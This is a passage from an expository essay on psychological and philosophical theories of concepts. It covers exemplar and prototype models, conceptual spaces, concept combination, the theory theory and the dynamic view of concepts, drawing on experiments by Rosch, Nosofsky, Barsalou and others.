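| Stored item | Category | Distance from 5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | A | 5 | 0.007 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.368 |
| 7 | B | 2 | 0.135 |

The similarities to A add up to about 0.013 and those to all four items to about 0.517, so the probability of A is about 3%. The average length of A's members is 5, but none of them is near 5, and the prototype doesn't preserve that information. Classifying by prototype would also misplace two of the four original items, since 4 is closer to A's average and 10 is closer to B's. With a smaller c, distant items count for more, so if c is 0.1, the probability of A rises to about 41%.

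Early evidence seemed to favour prototypes. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele made categories of dot patterns, each by randomly shifting the dots of an original pattern. People who had learned to sort the distorted patterns were better at sorting the originals, which they had never seen, than other new patterns. This suggested that they had worked out the average of the patterns in each category. But an exemplar theorist can explain the result too, because each original is similar to all the distorted versions of it in memory.

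In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), Nosofsky applied the same reasoning to a harder case. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth had taught people to sort descriptions of members of two imaginary clubs by age, education and marital status. The most typical description for each club never appeared in training. Participants later sorted these two descriptions with the most confidence, but they were surer of having seen the descriptions that had appeared often. Other psychologists had concluded that people must store both an abstract summary and particular examples. Nosofsky showed that the examples were enough if people used them differently for sorting and for recognition. To sort a description, they compare its similarity to one club's members with its similarity to the other's. To judge whether they have seen it before, they use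 its total similarity to everything in memory. With a single adjustable number, his model put the descriptions in nearly the same order as people did on both tasks, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.94.

Nosofsky explains typicality in much the same way, as an item's summed similarity to the stored members of its category. On this view, a robin is a typical bird because it resembles many of the birds we remember, and we don't need to store an average bird to judge it typical.

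But people don't always sort items the way Nosofsky's model predicts. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) discusses experiments by J. David Smith and John Paul Minda with items that have six features, each coded as 0 or 1. One category had the prototype 000000 and the other 111111, but the first also included an exception, 111101, that looks like a member of the second. People got such exceptions wrong early on and right later, as if they had started with a prototype and gradually memorised the examples that didn't fit it.

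*Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* describes an experiment in which a prototype model fitted 41 of the 71 participants best and an exemplar model fitted 14 best. Most of the others seemed to be guessing. The researchers had expected participants to rely on examples, because the training had involved remembering particular animals in particular scenes.

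*Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes an intermediate model called SUSTAIN, which represents a category by a few clusters of similar items. Someone could then have one summary for songbirds and another for penguins and their relatives. This seems more sensible than assuming that people always store a single average or every example. Both extremes still make membership depend on similarity, so the choice between them matters more to the psychology of memory than to whether concepts have to be anchored in the world.

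### Concepts as regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors based a theory of concepts on the idea of similarity as distance. Hernández Conde explains in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that points in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces represent objects, regions represent concepts, and objects that differ more are further apart. A colour space, for instance, has the dimensions hue, brightness and saturation. Steels's robots formed regions in a similar space when they invented words for colours.

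Prototypes can divide a whole space if every point belongs with the nearest one. On a line with prototypes at 2 and 6, the boundary is at 4. On a flat surface, the boundary between two prototypes is the straight line halfway between them. With more prototypes, these lines divide the surface into one cell per prototype, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. A few prototypes are therefore enough to sort every possible item, including ones nobody has encountered.

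Each cell is convex, which means that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, so is every shade between them. Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, the ones people could plausibly use in thinking, are convex. Convexity would make concepts easier to learn because a child who had seen a few reds could infer the rest. The exemplar model doesn't guarantee convexity. In the example with lengths, items near 0 and near 10 belong to A, while those in the middle belong to B.

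Hernández Conde objects that the cells have to be convex only if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind and counts equally for every concept. Suppose two prototypes lie at 0 and 6 on a line, and people are stricter about the second concept, so distance from its prototype counts double. The second concept then covers everything from 4 to 12. Items beyond 12 are again "nearer" to the first prototype, so the first concept's region is in two pieces. Gärdenfors has replied that how psychological distance works, and whether the resulting concepts are convex, are empirical questions. That is reasonable, but it makes convexity a prediction to test rather than a consequence of having prototypes. Hampton adds that some kinds of similarity may not fit into a space at all. Even for those that do, Douven and Gärdenfors, in *What Are Natural Concepts?*, call it an open question what distinguishes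 the regions that represent natural concepts from other regions.

### Where the features come from

All these models start with features or dimensions and do not explain how those come to be about the world. The students in Rosch and Mervis's study wrote down words such as "wheels", which they already understood. A prototype made of words therefore has the same problem as Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

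Harnad's detectors might supply the first features, and a prototype made of sensory features would be grounded in his sense. But a learner also has to find out which features matter, which was difficult for the imaginary machine PERC. Birds have eyes and skin as reliably as they have wings and beaks, yet we don't think of eyes as characteristic of birds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that wings matter because they help distinguish birds from other animals. It also points out that people often have to learn the features too. A child learning to read may see an M as an arrangement of lines and only later as a single shape.

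Nosofsky and Johansen argue that even when the features are settled, similarity depends on context, because people pay more attention to some dimensions than others. This helps them explain many experimental results, but it also means that similarity can't explain why people sort as they do until somebody explains what they attend to. Harnad's mushroom forager can learn what to attend to by getting sick, but it is harder to see how people would learn this for furniture.

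How people sort things may not settle what their concepts refer to. Hampton calls prototype theory "descriptivist", meaning that the information people store determines what falls under the concept. Taken literally, this makes some mistakes impossible. A child who calls Jupiter a star would be right, as long as Jupiter fits the child's prototype. A student who accepts bookends as furniture in March and rejects them in April would be right both times, because the concept would have changed in between. Verheyen and colleagues report that many theorists treat differences like the student's as permissible variation, which may be acceptable for furniture but isn't for stars.

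In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) replies that what belongs under a concept can depend on the physical world as experts describe it, on social convention or on a person's own experience. He thinks that most everyday words depend on convention and that words whose reference depends on scientific facts are fairly rare in conversation. This seems right about "sport", whose meaning may depend only on how people use the word. But a prototype can help someone recognise a whale without determining what a whale is. A person might recognise whales perfectly well by their resemblance to enormous fish, even though whales are mammals.

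## What similarity leaves out: odd numbers, disguised animals and combined concepts

Much of the evidence for prototypes comes from typicality ratings and from how quickly people sort typical items. Three psychologists tested whether such data show that a concept such as "bird" has no definition and that membership depends on resemblance. They collected the same kinds of data for concepts that do seem to have definitions.

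### Is 8 more even than 34?

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, used four categories from earlier typicality research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In one experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was. In another, the researchers timed people judging whether items belonged to a category. In a third, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree and then rated the items.

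The results for even numbers were similar to those for fruit. According to Laurence and Margolis, people rated 8 a better even number than 34 and confirmed more quickly that it was even, just as they confirmed more quickly that an orange is a fruit than that a fig is. In the third experiment, everyone agreed that a number is either even or not, but they still tended to rate 8 above 34. Many participants also thought that something is either a fruit or not.

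People rate some even numbers as better examples than others, even though an even number is defined exactly as a whole number divisible by 2. Graded ratings therefore can't show whether a concept is a definition or a prototype. "Fruit" may still lack a definition, but its graded ratings are not a good reason to think so.

People may rate 8 highly simply because they come across it often. In a later experiment, people learned artificial categories with strict rules, and how often they saw a member strongly affected how good an example they judged it to be. Laurence and Margolis suggest that people may also be counting the usual signs of membership, without believing that those signs make something a member. Grey hair and a habit of baking biscuits make a woman seem a typical grandmother, but people know that Tina Turner could be a grandmother without either.

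People who know a definition don't always use it. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that some educated adults classed 798 as odd, even without time pressure and even when they could state the rule. Two of its three digits are odd, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that almost all adults, including those in the study, know that only the last digit matters. A sizeable minority also believed that 400 is more even than 798. So people seem to rely on resemblance even for numbers, which gives some support to the prototype view as an account of how people sort things. But 798 is even by the participants' own rule, so their sorting can't determine which numbers are odd.

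### Animals in disguise

Animals are a problem for a prototype theorist who treats numbers as a special case and says that resemblance determines membership when there is no definition. In the Pepé Le Pew cartoons, a skunk courts a black cat that has accidentally got a stripe of white paint on it. We get the joke because we know that looking like a skunk doesn't make the cat a skunk.

Most people say that if a surgeon altered a dog to look like a raccoon, it would still be a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the psychologist Frank Keil's 1989 work, adds that even children say this. Laurence and Margolis describe a related study in which Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds about things that had lost their insides or their outsides. When a dog, for example, had lost its blood and bones, the children said 72% of the time that it was no longer a dog.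 When it had lost only its fur, they said 65% of the time that it still was one. Both figures are well short of unanimous. Losing blood and bones is also a much greater injury than losing fur, so the children might have been judging how much of the dog was left rather than which parts made it a dog.

Lance Rips (1989) told adults about a bird that came to look like an insect after toxic contamination. They judged it more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. If both judgements were based on similarity to the same prototype, they should have agreed. Rips concluded that people don't decide what something is by its similarity to a stored summary.

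The result has not held up well. Hampton's *Concepts in human adults* describes a replication that he published with Zachary Estes and Claire Simmons in 2007. When students judged both typicality and membership, as in the original study, 17 said the creature was still the same kind of thing and 12 said it wasn't. When other students judged only membership, 8 said it had kept its kind and 19 said it had changed. In a third experiment, most students again thought the creature was no longer a bird. Being asked both questions together may have encouraged people to answer them differently.

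These students may not have been going by appearance, however. Hampton and his colleagues think they reasoned that such a drastic change must have affected the creature's insides. If so, they agreed with Rips's participants that the insides matter, but disagreed about whether the insides had changed. The replication counts against the claim that people generally think an animal remains the same kind through any change, but it doesn't show that people judge an animal's kind by looks alone.

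People seem to think differently about artefacts, the things that people make. Simmons and Hampton asked people whether membership in various categories was all or nothing, and whether disputes about it were matters of fact or opinion. People were more inclined to believe in a hidden fact about animals and plants than about artefacts. This makes sense, since we can usually see what a chair is for, and its maker didn't give it a hidden nature that makes it a chair.

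A prototype theorist could reply that people give a very large weight to a hidden feature, such as "has the insides of a dog" or "had dogs for parents", when they judge membership. Hampton explained people's answers about whales in a similar way. This would account for the disguised dog, but it doesn't explain why people consider ancestry more important than fur, even though they have seen far more of dogs' fur than of dogs' parents.

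### The trouble with pet fish

Concepts also have to combine, as "pet" and "fish" do in "pet fish". The classical theory explains this easily, because a pet fish is whatever meets the conditions for both "pet" and "fish". If membership is a matter of degree, a theory needs some way to combine the degrees.

Early attempts used the theory of fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. Something can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, and its degree of membership in a combination of two sets is the lower of its degrees in each. If Felix is a cat to degree 0.9 and ferocious to degree 0.8, he is a ferocious cat to degree 0.8. Psychologists who treated typicality as a measure of membership could apply the same rule to typicality scores.

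Suppose that people gave these scores:

| Item | As a pet | As a fish | Lower score | As a pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goldfish | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

The rule works for the dog and the trout but not for the goldfish, which is a middling example of a pet and of a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish. The lower of two numbers can't be greater than either of them, so the rule implies that nothing can be a better example of a pet fish than it is of a fish.

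Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith (1981) made the same objection with striped apples, which are poor examples of apples but excellent examples of striped apples. Laurence and Margolis also discuss Osherson and Smith's example of "an apple that is not an apple". If a striped apple scores 0.3 as an apple, then in fuzzy set theory it scores 1 minus 0.3, or 0.7, as a non-apple. A combined concept gets the lower of the two scores, so the striped apple is an apple that is not an apple to degree 0.3, when the answer should be 0.

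Changing the formula wouldn't help if it still used only the two scores. To get this case right, it would have to turn 0.3 and 0.7 into 0, so it would also give 0 to anything that scored 0.3 as an apple and 0.7 as a striped thing, although such a thing could be a perfectly good striped apple.

One solution is to stop treating typicality as a degree of membership, as the study of even numbers suggests we should. A goldfish is fully a fish and, if somebody keeps it at home, fully a pet. Both membership scores are then 1, so the lower score is also 1, which is correct for a pet fish. But this does not explain why a goldfish is a typical pet fish.

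Edward Smith, Osherson and two colleagues tried to explain it in 1988 by combining features instead of scores. In their model, a concept such as "apple" has attributes, including colour and shape. Each attribute has a weight, and each of its possible values has votes that reflect how common it is. Suppose colour has 25 votes for red and 5 for green. In "green apple", the adjective moves all 30 votes to green and increases the weight of colour, but doesn't change shape. The model's predictions for phrases such as "red vegetable" and "long vegetable" had an average correlation of 0.70 with people's typicality ratings, and 0.88 for the vegetables alone.

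However, the model works only when an adjective changes a single attribute. Wooden spoons differ from metal ones in more than their material, because they are usually larger and people cook with them rather than eat with them. "Pet fish" is just as difficult. A typical pet is perhaps furry and affectionate and a typical fish grey and medium-sized, but a typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured and lives in a bowl. The bright colour doesn't come from either prototype. (Laurence and Margolis note that these lists of features are plausible guesses rather than experimental findings.)

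Hampton had already suggested that we learn what pet fish and wooden spoons are like partly from seeing them. People could first combine the prototypes and then correct the result from experience. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore (1996) replied that this amounts to treating "pet fish" as an idiom, a phrase that has to be learned whole. They argued:

- People can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, so concepts must combine in a systematic way.
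- Prototypes don't combine in a systematic way.
- So concepts aren't prototypes.

They added that many combined concepts have no prototype. Nobody knows what is typical of pet fish that live in Armenia and have recently swallowed their owners, but we understand the description. Laurence and Margolis answer that we know more about these fish than it seems. The fish must be large enough to swallow a person, so a white shark would be a better example than a goldfish. This is a fair reply, but it is hard to extend to "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" or "not a wolf".

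Hampton accepts that everyday concepts don't combine as logic requires. If all sofas have some property, then all uncomfortable handmade sofas must have it too, but people are more willing to believe the general statement than the specific one. This makes sense if people judge by resemblance to a typical sofa, because an uncomfortable handmade one resembles it less. But in 2007 Connolly and colleagues used a similar effect as evidence against the idea that people combine prototypes. They argued that if people kept a noun's typical features unless the adjective changed them, an unrelated adjective shouldn't make those features seem less likely.

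Hampton has also tested whether typicality and membership in combined categories are aspects of the same thing. Chater, Lyon and Myers objected that his rating scale measured both at once, so each judgement could distort the other. Their worry is reasonable, because people's answers about the bird and the insect in the story changed when researchers asked about membership alone.

The sofa result is good evidence that people often reason badly about combined categories, but it doesn't answer Fodor and Lepore's argument. A person who doubts that uncomfortable handmade sofas have legs still understands which sofas the question is about, without ever having seen one.

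### A core and a quick guess

A popular response, which Osherson and Smith helped to develop, is that a concept has two parts, a core and an identification procedure. The core determines what belongs to the concept, and people use it when they think carefully. The identification procedure lets them judge quickly from obvious clues. For "grandmother", the core would be "mother of a parent" and the procedure might be to check for grey hair.

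This accounts for the findings so far. The core of "even number" is divisibility by 2, while the procedure may respond to familiarity or to all the digits, which would explain the mistakes about 798. Careful thinkers use the core of "dog" to recognise that the disguised dog is still a dog. The failure of the "pet" and "fish" prototypes to combine isn't a problem if the cores of those concepts can be combined.

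The theory still needs an account of what the cores are. If they are definitions, it works for "grandmother" and "even number" but faces the usual problem of defining "game" and "knowledge". Laurence and Margolis point out that once the core determines membership and explains combination, the prototype seems merely associated with the concept. The theory would then be the classical theory with an added account of how people make quick guesses about membership.

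### Concepts as parts of theories

Many psychologists have concluded that the core is something like a theory. On this view, called the theory theory, a concept resembles a scientific term such as "gene", which gets its content from its role in explaining things. Even a child might have a rudimentary biology in which something inside a dog makes it a dog and causes it to bark and grow fur. Surgery on the fur wouldn't change this inner cause. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony added that people can have an "essence placeholder", a belief that such a cause exists without any idea of what it is.

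The theory theory also explains why a list of features isn't enough. Hampton imagines a car with a clockwork motor that drives only the windscreen wipers, fuel that heats only the cabin, and sails that pull it along. This car has a motor, needs fuel and propels itself, but it is very odd because these features aren't connected in the usual way.

Daniel Heussen and Hampton tested whether people care about such connections by asking how satisfying they found explanations such as "axes are dangerous because they are sharp". The best predictor of satisfaction was how far other participants thought an axe's danger depended on its sharpness. People's estimates of how often danger and sharpness occur together in man-made things did not improve the prediction. So people distinguish causes from mere correlations, while a simple prototype records both in the same way. But they don't necessarily need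 an explicit theory to tell which features are central. Hampton describes a neural network by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland that picks out central features from complex patterns of correlation, with no separate knowledge of causes.

It isn't clear how much knowledge counts as a theory. Laurence and Margolis report that the psychologist Susan Carey recognises only about a dozen such theories, while Gregory Murphy and Medin count almost any body of knowledge. The broad version risks being trivial, since nobody denies that people know things about dogs. Keil later found that people often have little idea how familiar machines work, although they think they know, which is a difficulty for the strict version.

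The analogy with science has had mixed success in explaining how children's concepts change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of the supposed revolutions in children's thinking may just be additions to what they already knew. A more convincing example of a revolution is the change that lets children distinguish weight from density and air from nothing.

### Too many beliefs to share

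If a concept's place in a theory determines its content, people with different theories should have different concepts. A vet and a city child believe very different things about horses. If all these beliefs help determine the concept, the vet and the child have different concepts, and the child's concept changes with every new fact the child learns about horses. Philosophers use the term holism for the view that all such beliefs help determine a concept's content.

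Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, describe a problem with some early models of memory, which treated a word's meaning as its position in a network of connected concepts. To represent the sentence "Fred placed a daisy in a lunchbox", such a model adds new connections between Fred, the daisy and the lunchbox. This changes the position of everything in the network, so learning what Fred did would change the meaning of every word, although it surely doesn't change even the meaning of "daisy".

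Holism also makes disagreement puzzling. If two doctors with different beliefs about measles have different concepts of measles, they can't contradict each other about its symptoms, because they are talking about different things. Neither can later change their mind about measles, since they would only be replacing one concept with another.

A theory theorist could say that only some beliefs determine content, but would then have to separate beliefs that are part of the concept from beliefs that are merely about horses. Quine attacked that distinction, and there is no obvious way to make it. Another reply is that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones, though it is disputed whether similarity is enough for sharing a concept.

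Laurence and Margolis mention a third possibility, in which a concept's role in thinking supplies much of its content but a causal relation to the world determines its reference. The vet and the child could then both think about horses despite their different theories. This seems the best way to keep the theory theory's account of reasoning without its difficulty explaining how people share concepts. It requires giving up the idea that a theory determines what a concept refers to, which was doubtful anyway. A doctor who believed that bad air caused measles was still thinking about measles, even though the doctor's theory was true of no disease.

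### Several structures, or no concepts at all

Perhaps pluralists are right that it was a mistake to look for a single structure. Laurence and Margolis proposed in 1999 that a concept might have an unstructured core, with a prototype and a theory attached. The core's causal relation to the world would determine what the concept refers to, and cores would combine to form thoughts. The prototype would explain quick sorting, and the theory would explain more careful reasoning. This resembles the earlier division into a core and a quick procedure, but the core no longer needs a definition. Defenders of this proposal do, however, have to say which of the many things people know about cats belong to the concept and which are merely associated with it.

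In 2009 the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf proposed instead that a person has several separate concepts of a cat, such as a prototype and a theory. It is hard to say what makes them all concepts of a cat. The natural answer is that they all refer to cats, but they may refer to different things if each structure determines its own reference. A prototype could exclude a hairless, three-legged cat that a biological theory would include. Laurence and Margolis avoid this problem because the core in their account determines reference for the whole concept.

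Edouard Machery argued in the same year that psychologists should stop using the notion of a concept. For Machery, a concept of a dog would be the information about dogs that people use in most of their higher thinking, including sorting, planning and understanding language. If concepts were a natural kind, as gold is, he reasoned, scientists should be able to discover many things they have in common beyond the features used to define them. He thought that prototypes, exemplars and theories had too little in common for this, so psychologists should study each separately.

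The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the replies to Machery by which step of his argument they reject. Some critics say that "concept" can be useful in psychology even if it covers varied structures, because those structures have related functions. Others say that his standard for natural kinds is too strict and would eliminate good categories from other sciences. Still others accept his standard and argue that concepts meet it.

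The first reply seems right. Biologists find it useful to call both a fly's eye and a person's eye "eyes" because both allow an animal to see, although their structures are very different. Psychologists can likewise talk about concepts to say that two people are thinking about the same kind of thing, and about prototypes or theories to explain how those people reason. Even if they followed Machery's advice, they would still need to explain what makes a prototype of cats about cats.

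## The dynamic view: concepts put together for the occasion

On the dynamic view, people put a concept together temporarily each time they think about something. They have no entry for "bird" or "cup" in memory to look up when needed, as they could if concepts were definitions, prototypes, remembered examples or theories. People know a great deal about birds, but they activate only part of that knowledge at a time. Which part depends on the cue (usually a word), on what they are trying to do, and on the situation.

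In *Flexible Conceptual Representations*, Truman and Kutas (2024) give two example sentences about cherries. In one, a woman's lips show that she has been eating cherries, which probably makes readers think of the fruit's colour. In the other, several cherries roll to the floor, which draws attention to their shape. They also describe an experiment in which people imagined either driving or washing a car, then judged whether various things were parts of a car. Those who imagined driving were quicker to confirm parts found inside, such as the steering wheel.

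The brain seems able to activate knowledge piecemeal like this because it handles different features of a thing in different areas. One patient with brain damage could not say whether a camel has a humped back but could still say whether camels live in Italy. According to the dynamic view, healthy people also constantly retrieve some facts about a thing without the rest, and no particular set of facts has to come back every time.

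### Cups full of mashed potato

In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people line drawings of containers and asked them to name each one. In one series the containers grew wider but not deeper, up to about two and a half times the width of the first. People called the narrow ones cups and the wide ones bowls, and disagreed about some in between. When Labov then asked them to imagine the same containers filled with mashed potato, they switched from "cup" to "bowl" at a narrower width. When they imagined cut flowers inside, they were more inclined to say "vase", especially if the container was tall.

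Labov even worked out a mathematical definition of "cup", which Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017) mentions in a short history of the question. It starts from a container that is as wide as it is deep. Let r be the amount by which the ratio of width to depth differs from 1. Up to a limit b, people always say "cup". Between b and an outer limit t, the probability falls steadily:

P("cup") = (t − r) ÷ (t − b)

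Features such as a handle, a saucer or a hot drink raise b. Suppose b is 0.5 and t is 1.5. A container twice as wide as it is deep has an r of 1, so the probability that someone calls it a cup is 0.5 ÷ 1, or 50%. If coffee raises b to 0.8 and t stays the same, the probability becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%.

People who cite Labov's cups in support of the dynamic view tend to overlook this formula. A person could store it in memory and apply it unchanged to every container, and the name would still change with the contents. The experiment is evidence against a stored entry that lists only shapes, but not against one that includes what cups are for.

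### Things to save from a burning house

Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket have little in common until the house catches fire. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, used this name for categories that people make up to achieve a goal, and which cut across the groups of similar things that we normally have words for. (This is the same Barsalou who later proposed that concepts consist of perceptual traces.)

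He first asked whether such categories have typical and less typical members, as "bird" does. Twelve students read short stories about people with a goal, such as Roy, who has double-crossed the Mafia. They then ranked six options by how good an example each was of "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". The options ranged from moving to the mountains of South America under a new identity to staying put in Las Vegas. Across eight such categories, agreement between students averaged 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each list included items that plainly didn't belong, which raised the average, and agreement among the clear members was only 0.54.

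Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as fruit and furniture. Twenty students named the first four examples they could think of in each. The 80 answers per category included, on average, about 20 different examples for the common categories and 37 for the ad hoc ones. People readily think of apples and oranges when asked for fruit, but they don't have a ready list of things that could fall on your head. Yet when 12 other students rated how typical various examples were, they agreed about as much for the ad hoc categories (0.56) as for the common ones (0.50).

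So people can produce orderly typicality ratings for a category they have never thought about, which is one more reason to doubt that the ratings for birds come from a stored prototype.

What makes something typical also differs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a good example of a food to eat on a diet is one that comes close to the ideal of having no calories, even though few foods have none. Its resemblance to other diet foods hardly matters. Ideals also affect typicality in some ordinary categories. People consider a vegetable more typical if it is nutritious, as well as if it resembles other vegetables.

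These findings fall well short of showing that every concept is made up on the spot. In 1983 Barsalou contrasted ad hoc categories with common ones, which he took to be well established in memory. People also build ad hoc categories out of what they already know. Someone in Glasgow who wants a holiday they can reach by train might come up with Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris, but only because they already know what trains are and where they go. And a category stops being ad hoc when people use it often. A frequent traveller has a settled idea of what to pack in a suitcase, and the encyclopedia suggests that "food" itself began as an ad hoc category and became useful enough to get its own word.

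### Disagreeing with yourself a week later

Barsalou went further in 1987, arguing that even judgements about common categories are unstable. Eleanor Rosch had reported correlations above 0.90 between the average typicality ratings of groups. Barsalou instead compared individuals within 20 groups and, according to Scott's *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (2003), found that the average correlation between two members of a group was only 0.30 to 0.60.

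Both figures can be right, because averaging removes individual differences. If two people's ratings have an average correlation of r, the average ratings of two separate groups of n people should have a correlation of about:

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.4 and 20 people in each group, this gives 8 ÷ 8.6, or 0.93. Rosch's high correlations could therefore have arisen even if the people in her groups disagreed a great deal.

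Each person's answers also changed over time. *Barsalou* (2012), a set of reading notes on the 1987 chapter, gives the correlation between a person's earlier and later ratings as about 0.92 after an hour and 0.80 after a week or more. Other tasks produced less consistency. Scott reports that when people listed the properties of things twice, a week apart, their two lists had an overlap of about 0.50, compared with about 0.20 for lists by different people. Truman and Kutas add that when Barsalou had people define words such as "bird" twice, two weeks apart, only about 66% of the content was the same.

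Barsalou concluded that fixed concepts in long-term memory are an "analytic fiction". Scott disagreed, pointing out that people hardly changed their ratings of very typical or very atypical items. Most of the changes were in the middle of the scale, where it is hard to choose between a 4 and a 5. People were also more consistent when they ranked items than when they scored them. And someone who leaves "has a beak" off a list of birds' features one day still knows that birds have beaks.

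In most studies, people rate a whole page of birds or vehicles at once, so they could be working out what the category means from the other items. To test this, Scott showed 31 students 200 items from ten categories, one at a time and in random order. Their average ratings still correlated at 0.81 to 0.97 with those Rosch had collected almost 30 years earlier. This is good evidence that the neighbouring items matter little. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because Scott compared group averages, which can hide a lot of individual variation, as the formula above shows. He also didn't test the same students twice.

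A person could produce a correlation of 0.80 either by looking up a fixed entry and using the scale a bit carelessly, or by building the concept afresh each time from the same memories. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know whether judgements change predictably with context.

### What the secretaries were drinking

When Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben (1983) gave people a sentence about two secretaries gossiping over a beverage during their midmorning break, people rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than they did without the sentence. Roth (1980), in *Context Effects on the Representation of Meaning*, had already used reading times to study how context affects category words. In such experiments, people read the name of a generally typical member faster than that of an atypical one when the preceding sentence was neutral, but not when it suggested a particular kind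 of bird or drink. Roth and Shoben concluded that context completely restructures typicality.

Point of view seemed to have a similar effect. American students told Barsalou that robins and sparrows were typical birds, but when he asked them to answer from a Chinese point of view they chose swans and peacocks. This result is less secure because a 2011 study by Kim and Murphy, which Dieciuc and Folstein describe, found that taking another perspective changed judgements of what was ideal but not of what was typical.

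Scott objects to both findings on the grounds that people may have been rating a different concept. They could have rated coffee as a drink that secretaries have in the morning, and peacocks as birds from a Chinese point of view. Roth and Shoben's instructions encouraged this, because they asked how well each item fitted what the word referred to "in the sentence". A dynamic theorist could answer that there is no other concept of a beverage behind the one the reader has in mind. But if the next sentence revealed that the secretaries were drinking milk, readers might be surprised but wouldn't doubt that milk was a beverage, so something about how they use the word has stayed the same across contexts.

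### "No idea is ever the same twice"

Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan think even this stability is an illusion. In *Ad hoc cognition* (2011), they proposed that people construct every concept, category and word meaning each time they use it. On this view, every word has infinitely many meanings, communication is only ever good enough, and "no idea is ever the same twice". They developed the argument in a 2015 chapter, *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts*.

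Some support for the dynamic view comes even from geometry. Lupyan found that people asked to draw a triangle were more likely to draw a symmetrical one resting on a flat base than people asked to draw a figure with three sides. Both descriptions apply to the same figures, but the word "triangle" brought a more typical example to mind.

If what a person has in mind determines what a word refers to, and what people have in mind is always changing, then words have no fixed referents. But something else might determine reference, such as the history of the word in a community. In that case, the referent of "horse" could stay the same while people's ideas of horses varied from moment to moment. Casasanto and Lupyan's evidence is about what people have in mind, so it can't establish that what they have in mind determines reference.

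In *Toward an Ecological Theory of Concepts*, Liane Gabora, Rosch and Diederik Aerts (2008) instead described concepts as bridges between mind and world that help to create meaning in a situation. They thought psychologists had gone wrong by treating concepts merely as identifiers that pick out what belongs to a category. In their mathematical model, a concept has many possible states, and a context moves it from one state to another with a certain probability. Each state has its own typical members and properties.

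Aerts and Gabora tried this out in 2005 by asking 81 people to rate how good an example of a pet each animal was in different contexts. People rated parrots highly when the pet was being taught to talk, and dogs highly when it was chewing a bone. When the pet was a fish, they rated goldfish and guppies highest, a result that the rule for combining typicality scores got wrong. However, Aerts and Gabora used these ratings to set the numbers in the model, so it describes the shifts but doesn't predict them.

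On this theory, what "pet" covers becomes definite only in a context. Gabora, Rosch and Aerts therefore reject a permanent link between concept and world but require a new one each time the concept is used. Their theory still needs something stable to determine the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Labov's formula similarly stays the same while its results change.

### Is anything retrieved every time?

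Edouard Machery, who wanted psychologists to give up the notion of a concept, still thinks that people have stable bodies of knowledge. In a 2015 chapter he argued that we retrieve some knowledge by default, that is, quickly, automatically and whatever the context. He takes this default knowledge to be what psychologists mean by a concept. We can also draw on other knowledge when a task requires it, so he can accept most of the findings about context while denying that everything we retrieve depends on it.

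Barsalou himself had found evidence for default knowledge. In an experiment he published in 1982, people read a sentence and then judged whether its subject had a certain property. They were just as quick to confirm that a skunk smells after a sentence about a skunk under a willow tree as after one about its stink. But they were quicker to confirm that a roof can be walked on if the sentence mentioned someone walking on it. In 1983 he suggested that "basketball" might always bring roundness to mind, but bring floating to mind only near water.

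Barsalou later changed his mind, and in 2015 he wrote with Lauren Lebois and Christine Wilson-Mendenhall that concepts "have no cores at all". They studied words such as "sky", which people associate with being high up. If "sky" always activated the idea of height, people should respond to it faster with an upward movement than with a downward one. In three experiments, this happened only when something in the task drew attention to height. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* likewise argues, against Machery, that no default body of knowledge serves most of our higher thinking.

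These results make it unlikely that any feature comes to mind in every context, but Machery's position would change little if he said "nearly every" instead. Truman and Kutas suggest asking how likely each feature is to become active, and how strongly, rather than whether there is a core. Features that were important before start with an advantage, which the context then increases or reduces.

For example, suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that "cherries" makes someone think of colour rather than shape. If a sentence about lips multiplies those odds by four, they become 12 to 1. If a sentence about cherries rolling away divides them by four, they become 3 to 4. The starting odds are the same, but the person is more likely to think of colour after the first sentence and shape after the second. Combining stable starting odds with context seems to describe the evidence better than either a fixed core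 or a completely new concept each time, though a theory with so many adjustable probabilities could be hard to refute.

### Changing your mind about whales

If a person never has the same concept twice, it is hard to see how anybody could change their mind about whales, because the old and new beliefs would involve different concepts. Holism has the same difficulty, but for the dynamic view it can arise within a single argument. "All whales are mammals, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air" is valid only if "mammals" means the same thing both times. Learning also requires some continuity from one occasion to the next. *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* proposes that a stored concept is stable enough to collect new information, while the version a person uses on a given occasion depends on the context.

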